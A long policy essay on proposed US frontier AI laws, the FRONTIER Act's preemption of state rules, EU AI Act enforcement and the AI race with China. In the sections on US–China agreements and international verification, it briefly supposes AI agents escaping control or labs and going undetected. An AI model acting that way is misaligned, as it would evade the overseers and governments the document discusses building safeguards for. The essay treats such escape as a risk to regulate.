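Another LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, raises a related worry about the under secretary who would write the rules. The commerce secretary would appoint this official without a Senate vote, although the Senate confirms every other under secretary in the department. The post suggests that this is left over from the June draft, in which the overseer headed an office, rather than a deliberate attempt to avoid scrutiny.

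In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a separate bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report on the draft from September. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophes. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and developers could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would override state AI laws. The senators had not agreed on who would run the safety tests or how much power the government should have. They had also published no text, so outsiders could not compare the draft's audits or penalties with those in the House bill.

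Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would go further. Their 2025 bill would require developers to submit models trained with more than 10^26 operations to the Energy Department for testing before selling them. The department could demand a model's code, training data and weights, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced plans for a permanent ban on "superintelligence", which they define partly as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance. Each of these proposals would set a federal standard, as the 2025 moratorium would have, but they appear to share little else with it.

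A blocking power applies to one dangerous AI model at a time. Neither the FRONTIER Act nor Anthropic's draft sets a general limit on how quickly developers may advance, so in Gan's model both proposals would leave the race about as fast as before, except when the government stopped a developer.

### What the preemption clause would remove

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that place "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of laws the clause targets. States could still regulate how businesses use AI, protect children, set purchasing rules for their own agencies and enforce general laws, such as those on fraud.

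The bill has several drafting problems that are largely separate from the choice between national and state rules. It sets no start date for preemption, so preemption would apparently begin on enactment. Large developers would have up to a year to publish their federal safety frameworks, and very large ones would not need a verifier until a year after the government had licensed one. California's law could therefore be preempted months before the federal duties took effect.

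*Congress Moves at Tech Pace* warns that a court might strike down the federal transparency rules but leave the ban on state rules in place, because nothing in the bill makes the ban depend on those rules. Adding one sentence to the bill could fix this.

On incident reporting, the ban also covers more companies than the federal duties do. Only developers of models above 10^26 operations would have to report incidents to the federal government, but the clause would bar states from requiring safety incident reports from any company that builds AI models. Read literally, it would leave smaller developers with no duty to report under either federal law or a state AI law.

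California could also point to the word "new" in the clause and argue that SB 53 imposes nothing new because it was already in force. If a court agreed, the clause would block new state requirements but leave existing ones in place. Trahan's summary makes clear that she and Obernolte meant to remove existing requirements too, but judges often give more weight to the text.

On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a revised bill that replaces the clause with floor preemption, so more protective state laws would remain in force. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, the revised bill would also widen incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their own successors. She has not released the full text. The same month, Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a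 Republican, released an outline of a separate bill, the SAFE AI Act.

### One audit rule under a floor and a ceiling

Suppose federal law requires every large developer to have one outside audit a year, and each audit costs $5 million. (The figures are invented.) State A requires two audits a year and forbids a developer to release a model there until it has fixed any serious problem the auditor finds. State B requires an audit only every two years.

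| | Ceiling | Floor |
|---|---|---|
| State A's rule | Displaced | Stands |
| State B's rule | Displaced | Displaced |
| Audits a year | One | Two, or three if State A does not accept the federal audit |
| Yearly cost | $5 million | $10 million or $15 million |
| Must fix serious problems before release | No | Yes, in State A |

The audit fees are trivial for a company of this size, but a delayed release would be expensive. Suppose a new model would bring in $500 million a month nationwide, State A has 12 percent of the customers, and a repair takes two months. Holding the model back in State A alone costs the developer $120 million in sales. If the developer cannot easily release the model in only some states, or does not want to explain why it is doing so, it delays the release nationwide and loses $1 billion. A developer that supports the federal audit could still fight hard for a ceiling.

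Rivals that sell in State A have to follow the same rule. Its purpose is to let a rival whose model passes its audit sell there while the other company makes repairs.

The fear of moving first is thus a reason for the federal duties but not for a ceiling, because either form of preemption leaves a national minimum that no developer can undercut. Supporters of a ceiling have the opposite fear, that one large state will demand too much of everyone. Revesz's analysis of environmental law allows for that possibility, but it is a different argument from the race to the bottom, and politicians who warn of such a race need it to justify a ceiling.

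A floor has its own difficulty because, as Broadband Breakfast points out, somebody will have to decide which state laws are "more protective". Two audits a year are stricter than one. But suppose State C requires an audit only every two years and does not let developers choose the auditor. It is unclear whether that protects the public more or less than a yearly audit by a firm of the developer's choice. Unless Trahan's full text says who decides or sets a test, developers and states will probably litigate the question law by law.

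### Who wants which standard

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants strong federal rules but opposes making them a ceiling on state law. Its president, Brad Carson, said the June draft took the current floor on state legislation and turned it "into a federal ceiling", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The group liked that the July bill included a power to halt a model, but objected that preemption no longer had an expiry date.

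The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, wants one set of rules for all 50 states. Keith reports that its president, Matt Schruers, said on a panel in December that the objective was a harmonised national approach, not preemption "for its own sake". A federal floor would not achieve that, because states could still set stricter rules. Trahan's office did not quote CCIA among the organisations praising the FRONTIER Act in July, even though the bill then set a ceiling on state rules for the subjects it covered.

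Alan Butler, EPIC's director, does not oppose a national law either. He argued on the same panel that Congress should match the strongest protections in any state, and that courts could then settle direct conflicts in the ordinary way. Companies would then get much of the consistency that Schruers wants, but with stricter rules than they would like. Another advocacy group, Public Knowledge, objected to preemption in the June draft but backed the FRONTIER Act after Obernolte and Trahan narrowed it, according to a statement from Trahan's office on Capitol Releases.

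Anthropic favors overriding some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, which are the subjects the FRONTIER Act covers. OpenAI also supports a federal framework, but Lehane's article shows that it would accept state laws as long as they match one another. Both companies are already subject to the state requirements and have more to fear from the next state law than from the existing ones.

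Doug Fiefia, the Utah lawmaker, has attacked preemption, but he told the panel that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states keep control of matters such as children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. The FRONTIER Act divides the work in much the same way. But Fiefia plans to bring back his own Utah bill, and the July clause would block much of it. He criticised the three-year freeze in the June draft, and the July version has no time limit, which is worse by his reasoning.

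Opposition to preemption crosses party lines. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called it a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. According to Hendrix (2026), *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, also criticised preemption in the June draft, while two trade groups for software and technology companies supported the draft.

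### Does a patchwork of state laws cost too much?

CCIA counted 1,134 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its chief economist estimated that federal preemption would benefit the federal government by about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from companies adopting AI faster. Broadband Breakfast points out that the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

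Few of the statutes in CCIA's count are frontier safety laws. Three states have enacted one, and all three laws follow the same template. Most of the other statutes would remain in force under the FRONTIER Act, because it leaves states free to regulate how people use AI. Bullock wrote in late 2025 that the state AI laws then in effect placed no significant burden on developers, but California's frontier law had not yet taken effect, and two other states have since enacted their own.

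Schruers's best example on the panel was age verification. Some states require online services to verify users' ages and also restrict the personal information they would need to do it. This is a real problem for companies that must satisfy both rules, but the FRONTIER Act expressly leaves age verification to the states, so the bill would not change the laws for which the patchwork argument is strongest.

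For frontier laws, the argument is stronger when applied to the future. Three similar laws are easy to follow, but twenty laws with different audit rules would not be, and engineers would spend time writing twenty versions of a report instead of improving safety. Congress could deal with much of this without a ceiling by requiring states to accept a federal audit or incident report wherever it meets their own requirements. In the example, this would save the developer $5 million a year and leave State A's stricter rule in place.

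### Would a federal rule protect the companies that already lead?

Trump dismissed the industry's calls for a slowdown in September, asking when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Economists who worry about regulatory capture usually answer that leaders seek regulation that will bankrupt other firms. Large employers may have welcomed workers' compensation partly for that reason, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission suspects AI companies of "moat-digging".

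The FRONTIER Act's coverage rules address most of this. A start-up that trains its models with fewer than 10^26 operations has no federal duties. One that reaches that threshold but spends less than $1 billion on AI over three years must publish a report on each new model and report incidents. Only larger developers must pay for audits. At the invented price of $5 million per audit, three yearly audits would cost a company that spends $1 billion on AI over those years 1.5 percent of that spending. That added cost will not keep anyone out of a market where computing power alone costs billions.

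A more serious danger is that developers could capture their inspectors. A very large developer would choose its own verifier from those with a federal licence. The verifier would be almost immune from lawsuits if a model it had assessed caused a catastrophe, except in cases of wilful misconduct that leads to death or serious injury. It could lose its licence if safeguards it had approved proved inadequate. But the official who could revoke the licence would answer to the commerce secretary, and an administration that liked the developer might not investigate closely.

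A ceiling makes this danger worse. If companies capture the federal regulator under a floor, a state can still pass a stricter law. Under a ceiling on the same subject, states can't do that, so an industry needs to win only once. CCIA might reply that a floor forces the industry to win fifty times, and that a state which misjudges the risk can impose its mistake on the whole country. Both points are fair, but Congress can overrule a state that goes too far.

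### Is it too early to write standards?

If developers cannot yet measure these dangers, a law passed in 2027 may require the wrong tests for years. Bullock concedes that regulating a new technology too early can lock in bad rules, and that this gives people who want early preemption a reasonable argument.

Fathom replies that the FRONTIER Act puts no single testing method into law. Verifiers would compete using methods they proposed themselves, and the government could revoke a verifier's licence when its methods became outdated. The under secretary would have to review the minimum requirements for safety frameworks every year. This is a good answer about testing, but verifiers that compete for developers' business may be tempted to test them too leniently.

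The under secretary could raise the bill's thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but could not lower them. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with a tenth of the computing power, those models would fall outside the law until Congress lowered the threshold. Obernolte and Trahan seem to have worried more about covering too many companies than about leaving out companies that should be covered.

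The objection also applies to preemption itself. Bullock shows that Congress and the states have always divided authority over new technologies gradually. Electricity reached American homes in the 1880s. Cities regulated it first, states began to take over in 1907, and Congress began regulating interstate wholesale sales only in 1935, after courts had ruled that states could not. Nobody in 1890 could have divided authority this way, because power could not yet travel far enough to cross a state border. Bullock concludes that Congress should preempt only narrow categories of state law, and only to the extent that it replaces them with federal rules.

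By that test, the FRONTIER Act is far better than the 2025 moratorium, because it regulates all three subjects it covers. But it still makes the division permanent, and if it is too early to settle the rules for developers, it is also too early to settle permanently who writes them. The June draft's three-year limit was a more modest answer to the same uncertainty, because Congress would have had to revisit both the duties and the preemption.

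### After the midterm elections

In November 2026 voters gave Democrats majorities in both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. The new Congress meets in January 2027, and bills that have not passed by then lapse. Obernolte had hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and a full House vote on a combined package in December. By 1 December he had not endorsed Trahan's revision, and Politico reported that she might go ahead without him.

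The House is now more likely to vote on a federal floor, which would let states set stricter rules, than on a ceiling, which would not. The leaders of the House Democrats' commission on AI rejected the June draft in a statement quoted in Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026), saying it did not "meet the enormity of the moment". Their party will control the House agenda in January, though its leaders had not decided whether to create a special committee on AI or leave the subject to existing committees.

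Passing a federal law would be difficult. Senate Democrats are four votes short of the 60 they need to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a veto would take a two-thirds majority in each chamber, which would require many Republican votes. The White House has been sceptical of strict requirements on AI companies, as Axios' *AI+ Government* reported when the June draft appeared. Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), sees openings for bipartisan bills but thinks divided government makes their scope and timing uncertain. A compromise would probably have to offer Republicans some preemption and Democrats some binding duties. The July bill offered both, but Trahan has since withdrawn part of that offer.

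States may act sooner. Democrats will hold 30 governorships and have taken full control of the government in six more states. If several of these states pass frontier AI laws with stricter audits in 2027, developers will want a federal ceiling on state rules more than they do now, but more members of Congress will be reluctant to override their own state's law.

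## The European Union's AI Act and competition with China

A federal law could bind every American frontier developer, but Chinese developers could keep building models outside its reach. Opponents of new rules therefore argue that a national mandate only shifts the disadvantage of moving first from a single company to the whole country. The European Union has already moved first. Its AI Act has placed legal duties on frontier developers since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. The EU postponed other parts of the act, partly out of concern about competitiveness, but kept the rules for frontier models. The United States and China have started talking about AI risks, but they have announced nothing that would slow either country down.

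### What the act requires of frontier developers

The AI Act covers "general-purpose AI models", its term for models that can do many different tasks. A company that offers one in the EU, wherever the company is based, generally has to document how the model works, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used to train the model.

Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which roughly correspond to the frontier models in American laws. The act presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, belong in this category, and the Commission can also designate smaller models. Developers have to test these models, reduce the risk of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The risks include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation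 and threats to fundamental rights, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). CSIS concludes that the EU covers more models, risks and kinds of harm than any American state law.

Unlike California's law, the AI Act also requires developers to reduce the risk itself. The Commission can therefore object that a safety framework is too weak, and as a last resort it can order a model off the market.

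The act leaves the details to a voluntary Code of Practice with three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A developer that signs the code can cite it as evidence of compliance, while one that doesn't must show in some other way that it meets the same legal duties. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral signed the whole code, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which suggests that it found other parts harder to accept. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act.

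### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's AI Office can demand documents, test a model itself, order changes and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3 percent of a developer's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of €40 billion, the maximum is €1.2 billion, far above California's cap.

The AI Office has few people to do this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026), while the American nuclear industry's own inspection body has 300. The office can also draw on a panel of 60 independent experts and has opened a channel for whistleblowers, according to *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* in The Brussels Times.

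In late August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Some concerned safety, security, outside testing and the monitoring of models already on sale. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If the answers are inadequate, the office can test a model itself. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* notes that developers of systemic-risk models received additional questions.

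By late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about the year's safety incidents, including how many there were, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter in which researchers, advocacy groups and two members of the European Parliament urge the Commission to go further. The signatories point out that the most demanding duties rely on developers' own accounts, and they want the EU to build the capacity to check them.

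The Commission therefore has much stronger powers than any American regulator of frontier AI, but in public it has mostly used them to ask questions. One campaigner told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. That period ends between early November 2026 and early February 2027.

Going first has also exposed the EU to pressure from the US government. After the EU announced an €890 million fine on Google under a separate competition law, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". EU officials who want to fine an American AI developer have to consider how the US might retaliate. The two-developer example leaves out this risk, because neither company in it can punish the other for complying.

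### What the EU postponed

In 2026 the EU amended the act through a package called the AI Omnibus, which delayed the rules for "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants.

| Part of the act | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Rules for high-risk uses | August 2026 | December 2027 |
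| Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Ban on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexual content | None | December 2026 |

In July 2025 dozens of European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the Commission for a two-year pause on the rules for high-risk uses and general-purpose models, arguing in part that complex and overlapping regulation threatened Europe's place in the AI race. The Commission refused, and the duties for general-purpose models began in August. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying only the high-risk rules.

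The Commission also had a practical reason to postpone the rules for high-risk systems. Companies were supposed to follow detailed technical standards that the standards bodies had not finished writing. This problem falls under the fifth condition, whether anyone can write down and check the standard. The missing standards make the Omnibus weaker evidence of competitive fear, because even a regulator unconcerned with competitiveness might have postponed rules that companies did not yet know how to follow.

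Another likely reason for the different treatment is that the rules fall on different companies. The high-risk rules affect many European businesses, as Colorado's discrimination law would have affected local ones. The heaviest duties for general-purpose models fall mostly on a few American companies, much as Illinois's audits fall on developers from other states. The EU thus shows that a government can go first with binding frontier rules when it has few domestic frontier developers. Its example is less useful for predicting what the United States would do, since such rules would put leading American companies at risk.

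### Withheld and delayed products

Europeans have sometimes had to wait for AI products because of EU law. In June 2024 Apple said it would hold back its new AI features in the EU, blaming the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. It did not release them on European iPhones until the following spring. In July 2024 Meta said it would not offer its next models that handle images as well as text in the EU, citing unpredictable regulation. Meta's main complaint was about privacy law and the use of Europeans' data for training.

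Both decisions show that a large company will hold a product back from the EU when it considers a rule expensive or unclear. A developer might do the same if the Commission demanded a costly safeguard under the AI Act. The decisions are not evidence of what the Act's duties for general-purpose models cost, because they came more than a year before those duties began. Governments outside the EU can also restrict access for safety reasons. According to CSIS, the US government issued an export control directive in June 2026 that blocked access to two Anthropic models for anyone who was not an American citizen.

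### The argument from China

American politicians in both parties describe AI as a race against China, and many conclude that the United States cannot afford strict rules. Law professors Arbel and Tokson reject that conclusion in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026). They quote Senator Ted Cruz, who wants to "outrace" China rather than burden developers with European-style regulation, and the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer, who warned that a country that falls behind on AI will also fall behind economically and militarily. Trump argued in September that winning would itself help address the risks, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). In November he said "I don't mind guardrails" but opposed any that would leave the country in "a deep second position" (The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*).

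A careful version of the argument has four steps.

1. An American mandate applies to companies that do business in the United States. A Chinese developer can build a frontier model, and the Chinese military can use it, without doing any business there.
2. If the mandate delays American developers, the delay comes out of the American lead.
3. The lead protects people. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls it the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.
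4. If a careless Chinese developer causes a catastrophe, it harms Americans too, however careful their own companies were.

This is a serious argument, and it matches the case in the two-developer example where a fine reaches only one of the rivals.

The argument becomes stronger if AI speeds up its own development. If AI capability doubles every six months in both countries and China is a year behind, American models stay four times as capable as Chinese ones. If a safety rule delays American developers by three months, the lead shrinks to nine months and American models are only about 2.8 times as capable. Arbel and Tokson recognise self-improvement as a possible route to a lasting lead, but expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to limit it. They may be right, though Amodei thinks self-improvement has already begun.

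### The size of the American lead

The public estimates of the lead disagree widely, partly because they measure different things.

| Measure | Estimate | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's estimate of the overall lead, September 2026 | At least a year, perhaps 18 months or two years | He gave no evidence |
| Difference in performance scores | Fell from 9 to 2 percent in 13 months | The figures date from 2025, and a score does not translate into months |
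| Time to match OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1 | Four months, until DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 | One case, in which DeepSeek already knew that the approach worked |
| Lag in advanced chips | "Probably many years", according to Bessent | Developers can partly make up for weaker chips with better methods |

Trump's figures come from CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The performance scores come from *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), an essay by a law professor who teaches in China. None of these estimates establishes how far apart the two countries' best models were at the end of 2026. The lead in chips may matter most over time, because a developer with far more computing power can run more experiments and serve more users even if a rival copies its best ideas.

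Chinese companies close part of the gap by learning from American models. One method is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers. Arbel and Tokson report Anthropic's claim that three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Beijing rejects the American accusations of distillation as groundless (The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*).

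Arbel and Tokson conclude that racing ahead often speeds up the follower. If so, slowing down would leave the follower with fewer new models to copy. They admit that some leads have lasted for decades, as in stealth aircraft and the machines that make advanced chips, because those technologies depend on factories and practical experience. AI depends both on knowledge that can be copied from models and on practical experience, so an American slowdown would probably slow Chinese developers somewhat, but less than American ones.

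### How much speed a safety rule would cost

Some types of rule shorten the lead much more than others. The table uses the lower end of Trump's estimate, a one-year lead, and assumes that Chinese developers do not slow down.

| Measure | Delay | Share of a one-year lead |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety framework | Close to none | Close to none |
| A pause like OpenAI's in September 2026 | 11 days | 3 percent |
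| A 90-day order under the FRONTIER Act | 90 days for one developer | At most 25 percent |
| The extra time that Amodei wants for safety work | One to two years | All of it, or more |

The 90-day order would probably reduce the country's lead by less than 25 percent, because other American developers could continue working. On these figures, competition with China is a poor reason to oppose disclosure rules or audits, but a strong reason to hesitate over a long, general slowdown that China has not joined.

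Abiri goes further and argues that good regulation helps innovation, but his evidence is weaker than his claim. In one pilot, 67 percent of participants said a federal risk management framework had streamlined their work, but the framework is voluntary. He also cites a 15 percent rise in funding for financial start-ups that entered a "regulatory sandbox". A sandbox lets companies test products under a regulator's supervision, often with some of the usual rules relaxed, so the result might equally support lighter regulation. Neither example involves a rule that makes a company hold back a finished product.

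The United States can also protect its lead by slowing China down. On 16 November the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Export controls and domestic safety rules are separate decisions, and a government that wants to stay ahead can adopt both.

### China's own rules

Trump also falsely claims that "China has no guardrails" (Financial Express, *'China has no guardrails'*). Since August 2023, China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have required companies to complete a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a service that could influence public opinion. China has also required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025.

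These rules are binding, and they are stricter than California's in one respect, because a company must satisfy officials before it launches. Chinese developers narrowed the gap with American ones while subject to these rules, so a pre-release requirement does not necessarily prevent a country's companies from competing.

However, the 2023 measures are largely about political control of content, and they exempt models that a company does not offer to the public, so they would not stop a developer from running a dangerous model internally. Abiri also cites the legal scholar Angela Zhang, who describes China's AI rules as "strategically lenient", designed to help domestic companies keep up in the global race. China regulates AI, but it has not shown that it would accept a serious delay for safety.

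### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China agreed in May 2026 to hold a formal dialogue on AI, which Beijing confirmed after Trump's visit (South China Morning Post, 2026). In September, Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng negotiated for 12 hours in New York. Bessent said the next step would be shared protocols for uncontrollable AI agents and for cyber and biological weapons in the hands of non-state groups, according to Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit*.

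Trump and President Xi Jinping then approved the dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. They did not say when the channel would open, which incidents it would cover or what information each side would share (InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026)). In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). He did not say whether the channel was working, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026).

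On 19 November, in Shenzhen, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Xi also called for joint work to keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

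An incident channel is a sensible place to start, because each country benefits from being warned about an escaped agent and loses little competitive advantage by warning the other. Limits on development are much harder. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two rivals can restrain themselves if both consider racing dangerous enough and each can quickly detect cheating. Neither government seems convinced of the danger. China's foreign ministry has called proposals to slow AI development "fear-mongering", and Trump has called fears of an AI takeover a "hoax". Before the September summit, he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

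The two governments may therefore think the danger is too small to justify even a joint agreement. Better ways to detect cheating would not help until at least one of them changed its mind about the risk. A serious incident could quickly bring about that change, and the channel might then become useful for more than warnings.

### What an international rule would have to verify

Inspectors would face a different problem with each kind of rule.

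| Rule | What inspectors would have to check | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Report serious incidents | Whether a country has concealed one | Outsiders may notice an attack on their own systems, but not an escape that stays inside a laboratory |
| Test models before release | Whether the released model is the one that passed | Inspectors need access to commercial and military secrets |
| Limit the size of training runs | How many advanced chips a country has and what they are doing | A data centre is easy to see, but its calculations are not |
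| Keep humans involved in military decisions | How weapons software works in combat | A military can change the software without any visible sign |

A limit on training runs is probably the easiest of these to check, because frontier training needs many specialised chips and a lot of electricity. But the limit would become less useful as developers learned to build equally capable models with less computing power. Counting chips would also become harder if China made more of its own. Bessent said in November that China was ordering few of the American chips it could still buy, because it was trying to build its own supply.

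How quickly inspectors can detect cheating matters as much as what they inspect. Suppose the United States and China agree to stop at their current levels, with the United States a year ahead, and inspectors take six months to discover a secret training run. By cheating, China could halve the American lead before anyone noticed, while the United States could extend its lead to 18 months. The country that is behind may therefore need faster inspections before it can accept an agreement, and the Chinese government would have to trust inspectors inside American companies at least as much as the American government would have to trust inspectors inside Chinese ones.

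### No government above governments

In 1935 Congress could use the tax offset to press reluctant states to act. No international body can tax American and Chinese developers in this way. The United Nations Security Council can issue binding orders, but China and the United States can each veto them. A treaty binds only the countries that join it, and most treaties let them leave.

Governments also disagree about who should write international rules. Xi has proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, possibly based in Shanghai, while the United States has rejected efforts to regulate AI through international bodies, according to Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. The EU is pursuing a global agreement through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. Uuk reports that EU leaders hope Trump's losses in the midterm elections will make an agreement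 more likely.

A large market can do part of what Congress did. The EU's carbon border charge, for example, makes importers of steel and some other goods pay for the emissions from production, minus any carbon price the producer has already paid abroad. The exporter's government therefore has a reason to collect the money itself, much as American states did in 1935. A group of countries could similarly admit AI models to their markets only if the developer met a common safety standard, and accept another country's inspections if they were equally strict.

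This would put pressure on Chinese companies that wanted European or American customers, but it would have little effect on those that sold mainly in China and none on models that the Chinese military built for itself. Access to American chips gives the US government a second source of leverage, but that leverage will weaken as China learns to make its own chips.
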